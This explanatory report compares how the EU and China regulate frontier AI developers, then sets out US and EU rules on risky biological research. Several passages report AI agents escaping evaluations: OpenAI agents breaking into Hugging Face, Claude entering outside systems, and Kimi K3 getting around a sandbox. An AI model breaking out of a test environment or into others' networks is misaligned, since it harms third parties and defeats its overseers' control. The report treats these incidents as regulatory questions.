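The Code had 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Its refusal did not exempt its models from Article 55, but it left the company to devise and defend its own method of compliance.

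### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The act does not require a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model. The Commission supervises mainly by asking for information, testing models and ordering changes. It can require a provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see how officials are testing the model. Outside experts may evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf, after a check on their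 ties to the provider and other AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Officials in California and New York have much less access and depend largely on what developers write in their reports.

The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if the provider appears to have infringed the act and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. An order like the US directive against Claude Fable would therefore need a preliminary finding that the provider had broken a specific law.

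Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores an order. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. SB 53's maximum is much lower, at $1 million per violation, although California could seek penalties for several violations.

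Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU delayed some of the AI Act's best-known rules, but not those for general-purpose models. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), has been in force since 27 July. It mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning products and uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise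 those companies.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

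The Omnibus changes only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6). The old version let the Commission approve a code of practice through a legal act and give it general validity across the EU. Under the new version, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Commission has therefore lost one possible way to extend the Code to companies that refused to sign.

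The Omnibus also gives the AI Office more power over products. When a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office now generally supervises the system as well as the model, with exceptions for areas such as medical devices and law enforcement. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that will not cooperate. A frontier developer may thus have gained time on high-risk products but come under closer supervision overall.

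### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is now looking at incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Irregular, a company helping with the tests, had misconfigured them, giving Claude real internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

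In October the AI Office asked both companies for information about safety, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or possibly in January. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

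### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The companies' most obvious defence is that the act does not apply to a model before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, concludes that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a company would struggle to use that exclusion for a model it intends to sell.

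According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position makes practical sense, because the reason for leaving tests alone is weaker once they harm outsiders, but it is harder to reconcile with the text. The act says a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a server affects the market without anyone having supplied it to a customer.

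The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on how it performs. An accidental escape fits this definition poorly, although an evaluation with a live internet connection might sound like real-world testing.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks from the development of models with systemic risk, as well as from their release. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only on release. The Commission's 2024 guidance also says that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, which would treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal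 research. A developer could answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and that the definition of such models excludes those still in development. It could add that "development" in Article 55 refers to the past development of a model that is later sold.

Whether the act applies may depend largely on which models the agents were running. If a model was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion for work before release would be hard to invoke, and the parties might instead argue about whether a test version with weaker safeguards was the same model. Both companies signed the Code, whose safety chapter calls for managing risks throughout a model's life. But the Code cannot extend the act, so their signatures do not settle whether the act applies.

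OpenAI could also object to any fine because the Hugging Face intrusion took place in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaking them. The Commission might avoid this objection by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company did not correct.

If the exemption covers all testing before release, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without any obligations to the AI Office under Article 55. If it does not, the Commission could demand risk assessments for experiments in American laboratories, and President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. Either company could challenge an adverse decision before the EU courts, which would then have to decide when a model moves from testing to being on the market.

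## What must a frontier AI developer do in China?

China has no national statute devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. Ministries wrote most of the binding rules for AI companies, and the main ones apply when a company offers a service to the public, regardless of its revenue or the computing power used in training. A small chatbot open to everyone may have to pass a security assessment, but a laboratory can train a far more capable model for its own use without one. This matters because Chinese developers are close to the frontier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones.

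### Statutes, measures and standards

China's National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Ministries issue "measures" and "provisions", which also bind companies, though most penalties for breaking them come from the statutes. Technical standards add detail. China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to industry ministry officials quoted in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

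Some standards are mandatory and others only recommended. Under the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), network products and services must meet the mandatory requirements of national standards, so a mandatory standard has much the same effect as a regulation. A recommended standard can still matter if officials use it to judge an application.

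The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. It and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through a programming interface.

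### Launching a public service

Under Article 7 of the Interim Measures, a company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the mainland public must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources. It must respect intellectual property, and it needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information. It must also take effective steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data, the company must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work.

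Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids model output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene or false. Providers must also take measures against discrimination and respect other people's privacy and reputation. Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it cannot blame an unlawful answer solely on the user.

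Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The phrase comes from earlier internet rules and is broad enough to cover most general chatbots. The Measures do not include a method for testing models. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, supplied one in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A recommended national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

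The 2024 document told companies to reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample was illegal or harmful. It then set tests for the finished model:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
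- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The document listed 31 risks in five groups: breaches of socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. No group was devoted to weapons or loss of control, the main dangers addressed by California's SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

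The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. It then files the results with the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews them and passes them to the national office. This service filing is separate from the algorithm filing, an online form that older rules require within ten working days of launch. Regulators expect companies to complete the service filing before opening to the public, so it works much like a licence, although the Interim Measures do not call it one. An app that only calls another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration with the local office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had counted 302 completed filings.

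The company must also label what the model produces. The Interim Measures refer to 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for synthetic media, and more detailed labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. They require both a notice that a person can see or hear, such as words on an image or a spoken statement in an audio clip, and data inside the file that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Online platforms must check uploaded files for that data and warn users when they find it. A provider may omit the notice if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep a record for at least six months.

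After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model (by retraining it, for example) and report to the authorities. It must also act against anyone who uses its service to break the law, handle complaints, protect the information users type in, and guard against overuse by children. Inspectors can ask it to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide technical help. California's regulators have no comparable way to examine a model, although the Measures give much less detail than the EU's 2026 regulation about how deep an inspection may go.

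### Internal models and released weights

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, however capable the model is. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally. Lawyers still disagree about whether EU law requires this.

| What the developer does | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
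|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot or programming interface for the mainland public | Yes, with an assessment and filing if the service could influence public opinion |
| Offers the public an app built on another company's filed model | Yes, usually with the lighter registration |
| Uses a model only for its own research or work | No |
| Serves only users outside mainland China | No |
| Publishes a model's weights without running a service | Probably not, though the text does not mention weights |

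The last row matters most in China, where developers increasingly publish their weights. The duties fall on whoever "provides" a service, so a firm that downloads an open-weight model and turns it into a public chatbot has to comply. The 2024 technical document limited firms to building on foundation models that had already completed filing. This gave the CAC some indirect influence over the original developers, who had a reason to file if they wanted Chinese businesses to use their weights.

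Many leading developers file anyway because they run their own chatbots. But the assessment covers the service, which may combine the model with keyword filters and other controls. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those controls.

Under Article 20, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against a service from outside mainland China that breaks the rules. In practice, this means blocking the service.

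### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the law's first provision on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not require developers to file, test or report anything, and it carries no penalty.

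The law's older duties do bind AI companies, because they apply to anyone who operates a network. An operator must protect its data against leaks and theft, keep network logs for at least six months, prepare for security incidents, and report them as regulations require. Unlike SB 53's reporting rule, these duties could cover a theft of model weights that hurt nobody. The law also forbids breaking into other people's networks. It does not specify how this ban applies when an AI agent breaks in without being instructed to, as happened at Hugging Face.

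The amendment raised the maximum fine for an ordinary network operator whose security failure has grave consequences, such as a large data leak, from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum is 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million). The translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* shows that the same maximum applies to any operator that fails to stop or remove prohibited content, if the effects are especially serious. An ordinary AI company could therefore be fined five times as much for failing to control content as for a large data leak.

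These sums are close to California's maximum penalty and far below the EU's. A large developer would have more to fear from being ordered to suspend its service or losing its business licence, both of which the law allows. Managers can also be fined personally, up to 1 million yuan.

Since January, the law has also made foreign organisations liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, where previously they were liable only for harming its critical information infrastructure. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can freeze their assets. An American company whose AI agents escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese network could in principle face such sanctions.

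### How much enforcement is there?

The CAC publishes lists of the services that have completed filing, but not the assessments behind them, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests are to pass or how often officials reject a company. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The targets included unfiled services and tools for faking a person's face or voice. These figures indicate that the regulator acts against content and unregistered apps, but not whether anyone checks the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

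Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that compliance testing still needed improvement. Wang said China urgently needed regular professional testing on contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safety guardrails. A regulator would most need to test the strength of a frontier model's guardrails.

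Comparative research does not show how well China enforces its rules. Prabhakar and colleagues score the AI policies of China, the EU and six other countries on what they provide on paper, and do not estimate how well governments enforce them. There is therefore little evidence, at least on catastrophic risk, that China's rules are stricter than Western ones in practice.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

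Chinese officials and researchers have written about catastrophic risk mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document. TC260 published the first version in 2024 and released version 2.0 with China's computer emergency response centre in September 2025. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. Version 2.0 warns that faults in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. For such faults, it proposes only more thorough assessment. It also warns that terrorists might use AI to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical knowledge, and suggests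 keeping sensitive data in those fields out of training. To address loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final say at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

Version 2.0 also proposed grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. The labelling rules are evidence for this view. TC260 had included labelling in a plan for standards to implement the first framework, and some of those standards were in force within months.

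TC260 replaced version 2.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026 with version 3.0, prepared under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may become unable to foresee or control how fast and in what direction it develops. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) said the new version sets out recommendations, so it is still guidance.

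Much of the new material in Version 3.0 concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in OhmyNews, compares its approach to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, has a person approve high-risk actions, and cancels the agent's credentials when it retires it. Version 3.0 also has five grades of risk and a plan for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under supervision with some protection from liability. Its list of risks is wider than the American one and includes threats to ideological security and supply chains disrupted by other countries' export controls.

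Some of the advice on agents may soon become compulsory. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a republished Reuters report, adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Chinese developers face this risk too. Researchers said that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a sandbox during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

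A mandatory standard would make the advice on agents legally binding under the Cybersecurity Law. The standard's final text would determine whether it covers an agent still inside a laboratory. The law refers to network products and services, and a developer could argue that an unreleased agent is neither.

### The plan for broader legislation

The government has changed its position on a general AI law more than once. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the amendment as a shift from a single comprehensive law, which had stalled, to a more flexible approach. By May 2026, comprehensive legislation was again one of the year's priorities, as Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng announced in Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

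On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), said that China would speed up the work. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* gives the fullest account. The government intends to legislate on data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses, and write safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI systems from development to operation. Developers and operators would have to manage risks more closely and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To soften the effect, Wang promised transition periods, guidance and sandboxes for particular industries. The government also plans to keep encouraging open AI development until at least 2030.

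Life-cycle standards could close the largest gap in the present rules, because they would apply before a company offers anything to the public. The disclosure duty could bring China closer to California and the EU, depending on what counts as an incident and who receives the report. Neither is binding yet, and other parts of the programme are also in draft. The National Data Administration, for example, is taking comments until 6 December on proposals to help AI developers use data, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

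Later in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the analysis of Framework 2.0, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

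An essay in *Qiushi* creates no legal duty, but it matters politically because Party officials read the journal for signs of what the leadership thinks. An essay there can make it safer for regulators to raise a subject and for researchers to seek funding to study it. But jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay also did not call for AI development to slow down. A mandatory test for loss of control in the new standards would be a better sign of a policy change.

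### Draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface would not count as an export. The United States took the opposite position in its June directive on Claude Fable.

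The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, so weights that anyone can already download would stay outside the controls. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A developer about to publish new weights that contain a listed technology would probably have to use this procedure, because the technology would not yet be public and so would not be exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

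The list is only a proposal, but until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The government can use registration to track what is leaving the country, but it would need a licensing requirement to refuse an export.

If the ministry adopts the draft, Chinese officials could gain a say over some open-weight models before release, which the Interim Measures do not give them. But they would decide only whether a technology may leave China, and a model could pass that review without being tested for safety.

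## Which biological experiments does each jurisdiction restrict?

The United States refuses federal money to a broad class of dangerous experiments, but a laboratory that takes no federal money can still carry out many of them legally. EU and Chinese rules bind private laboratories as well as public ones, and depend mainly on how dangerous an organism is and how secure the laboratory is. Neither the EU nor China has a comparable list of forbidden experimental outcomes, so an experiment that no US agency may fund could go ahead with a permit in Germany or China.

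### The seven outcomes

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to write a stricter policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. By that September, the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, Reason (2025) reported. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, stopped supporting such work in countries of concern and suspended it elsewhere, according to a June 2025 notice quoted by the University of Maine.

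The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it eight days later. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting useful immunity or making a vaccine less effective;
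3. making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that fills hospitals and strains the health system, or heavy trade losses for farmers. The harm can also come from information, such as a published result that would help someone cause an outbreak.

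This extra condition matters because ordinary biology experiments often produce something on the list. For example, researchers routinely give laboratory bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance so that they can tell which cells have taken up new DNA. If the strain is harmless and doctors do not rely on the drug, nobody would expect the experiment to make large numbers of people seriously ill.

The policy covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food supplies or the environment, and has no list of pathogens. Its 2024 predecessor relied mainly on lists, which are easier to apply but can miss a newly discovered or engineered virus. A footnote to the new policy extends the first outcome to mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

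### Prohibited and "potential" research

Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with serious consequences for society, is classed separately as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may fund it only after an independent federal body has reviewed it to make sure it does not meet the definition of the prohibited kind.

The policy classifies experiments by how likely experts think an outcome is. An experiment falls outside both categories if they think the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. It needs review if they expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and no agency may fund it if the risk is "substantial". The policy gives no numbers for these terms, so two reviewers could agree that an experiment has a one-in-ten chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether the government may fund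 it.

The text's definitions also seem to conflict with its review process. Researchers must submit a risk mitigation plan for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, but the definitions state that such a plan is not a way to allow that research. Read literally, this would rule out the research that the review exists to permit. The government more likely means that the plan must change the experiment until the dangerous outcome is no longer realistic, but agencies will have to make that clear.

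The policy also bars federal funding for all life sciences research in a country of concern, and for research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. This ban applies regardless of risk, so it would cover a study of rice yields as well as one of bat viruses. The intelligence director and three cabinet secretaries are to list those of concern, and the 2025 order gave China as an example. In other countries, an agency may fund research that could threaten health or security only after assessing whether the institution meets US oversight standards.

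Agencies can add their own conditions. In October 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers objected that this conflicted with the network's mission. Collecting a natural virus does not enhance it, so the condition restricts work that the seven outcomes do not cover.

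### From attestation to federal review

A proposal for federal money passes through these steps:

1. The principal investigator, who leads the project, decides whether it meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the investigator and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits before applying. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official certifies that every application is accurate.
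3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that the applicants missed. If it is considering a project with dangerous potential, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan.
4. A single review body serving all federal agencies examines these documents. It should make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving them, or within 30 days in an expedited case, such as a declared health emergency.
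5. The agency decides whether to fund the project and writes the safeguards into the terms of the award.

The 90 days are a target "to the extent practicable", and they exclude the time the university and the agency take before the review body receives the file. A project could therefore wait much longer.

The institution's committee then checks the project at least once a year. If the project turns out to meet the definition of prohibited research, the investigator must stop at once and tell the committee, the designated official and the agency within 24 hours.

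The first step is important because most proposals will carry a negative attestation, a statement that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of these statements each year, but it could audit far fewer.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Agencies must state in awards that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which provides a basis for a claim under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by deception, and a whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the recovery. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain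 Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, lists this exposure among the main risks for institutions.

### Overlapping deadlines

The policy sets deadlines that run from 20 July 2026:

| Deadline | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 18 October 2026 | The federal review body |
| 120 days | 17 November 2026 | The list of entities of concern, and agencies' guidance to research institutions |
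| 180 days | 16 January 2027 | Each agency's own implementation guidance, new award terms, and institutions' committees and designated officials |

The policy gives agencies two deadlines for guidance, 120 days in one section and 180 in another. These may apply to two kinds of document, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, gives 120 days as the deadline for both. An agency that took the full 180 days would publish its guidance on the same day as the universities' deadline for having their committees in place.

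It is unclear whether agencies met the autumn deadlines. In late September, the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, mentioned community feedback on new implementation guidance, so at least some guidance was under discussion by then. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy on 17 November, the day the list of entities of concern was due, but did not mention a list or any agency guidance.

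According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, work that NIH flagged as potentially dangerous in 2025 is to stay paused until the agency's own implementation requirements are ready. The pause is stricter than the policy itself, because researchers cannot resume even projects that a review might allow.

### Private laboratories and the Select Agent Program

The policy's restrictions depend on who pays for the experiment and where it takes place. If a federal grant pays for it, the full ban applies. If a foundation pays for the same experiment at a university that receives federal life sciences money, the university must evaluate it and report it to its main federal funder every year, but the policy does not forbid it. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, although refusing may count against it if it later applies for a grant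 or contract.

The government acknowledges this gap in a footnote, which says that stopping all such research in the United States would need further legislation. A working group is to consider rules for private funding. The training organisation CITI Program notes that Executive Order 14292 had separately called for a strategy on research without federal money.

The main federal pathogen rules that bind private laboratories come from the Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run under a 2002 bioterrorism statute. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any of several dozen listed agents and toxins. The FBI vets everyone who will have access, and the laboratory must follow security and biosafety plans and report any theft, loss or release. Possessing a listed agent without registering is punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute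 also allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

The program regulates who possesses listed agents more than what they use them for. It requires specific approval for a few restricted experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors need, but these cover much less than the policy's seven outcomes. A company working with an unlisted virus does not have to register, even if no federal agency could fund its experiment.

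Everyday laboratory safety rules also apply largely as a condition of funding. NIH's current biosafety guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA at institutions it supports. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins. Institutions would need NIH to approve a written assurance, valid for four years, according to NIH's table of changes (2026). The new policy would remain a term of NIH awards.

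### Virologists' objections

Many scientists object more to the policy's broad, vague definitions than to oversight itself. In a statement issued the day after its release, the American Society for Microbiology called the line between prohibited and potential research ambiguous and warned that a broad ban with high penalties would leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Some supporters of tighter rules are also concerned about the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could be either too permissive or too restrictive in practice (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

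The penalties make the vagueness more harmful. A researcher who wrongly attests that a project is safe could lose five years of funding, while one who declares a harmless project risky loses only time. Cautious researchers will therefore send borderline work for review or avoid the subject. If many over-report, the review body will have less time for the few projects that need close attention.

Others dispute the case for a ban. Allen Segal, the microbiology society's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill (Infection Control Today, *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026).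 The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists other options for Congress, including limits on where such work may take place and support for safer ways of studying how viruses evolve.

In reply, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with a single standard. It adds that the government does not intend to impede basic research or its publication, and that the development of vaccines and other countermeasures may continue. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argues in a Wall Street Journal article that some research is too risky to pursue, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). When Trump signed the 2025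 order, Bhattacharya said it let the public refuse a risk that scientists had been taking on its behalf.

That last argument is serious because people far from a laboratory would suffer most of the harm from an escape and have no say in the experiment. It supports independent review of the riskiest work and partly answers Doran's question about the gap. The government's auditors had also found fault with the earlier system. In January 2026, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) recommended that the health department tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces these risks. The new review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

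The government's answer to the objection about vagueness is weaker. Researchers cannot tell from good intentions whether the policy restricts an experiment, and under a footnote on medical countermeasures, their benefits need only "be weighed" against the harm. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, welcomes its flexibility in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. Agencies could keep that flexibility and still address much of the objection by publishing worked examples of restricted and unrestricted experiments.

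### The European Union's two safety directives

EU law regulates the same research through workplace and environmental safety rules. Directive 2000/54/EC protects people who may be exposed to biological agents at work, in public institutes and private companies alike. It sorts agents that infect humans into four groups, from group 1, which is unlikely to cause disease, to group 4, which causes severe disease, is likely to spread in the community and usually has no effective treatment. Employers must assess the risk, use a safer agent where the work allows it and apply containment measures that match the group. They must also notify the national authority at least 30 days before first using agents from group 2, 3 or 4, and immediately report any accident that may have released an agent capable of causing severe illness.

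Directive 2009/41/EC adds rules for genetically modified micro-organisms, a term that includes viruses. Before starting, the user must assess the harm that the original and modified organisms could do to people and the environment. This assessment puts the work into one of four classes, from negligible to high risk. The laboratory needs the authority's written consent before starting class 3 or 4 work. If the authority has already cleared the premises for work of that class, it has 45 days to decide, and otherwise it has 90.

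This consent comes closest to the American federal review, but it depends on whether the containment is good enough for the risk and whether there is an emergency plan, not on whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The directive forbids no category of experiment. An authority could refuse consent to a poorly protected laboratory, but it would need some other legal basis to refuse a well-protected one because the experiment seemed pointless.

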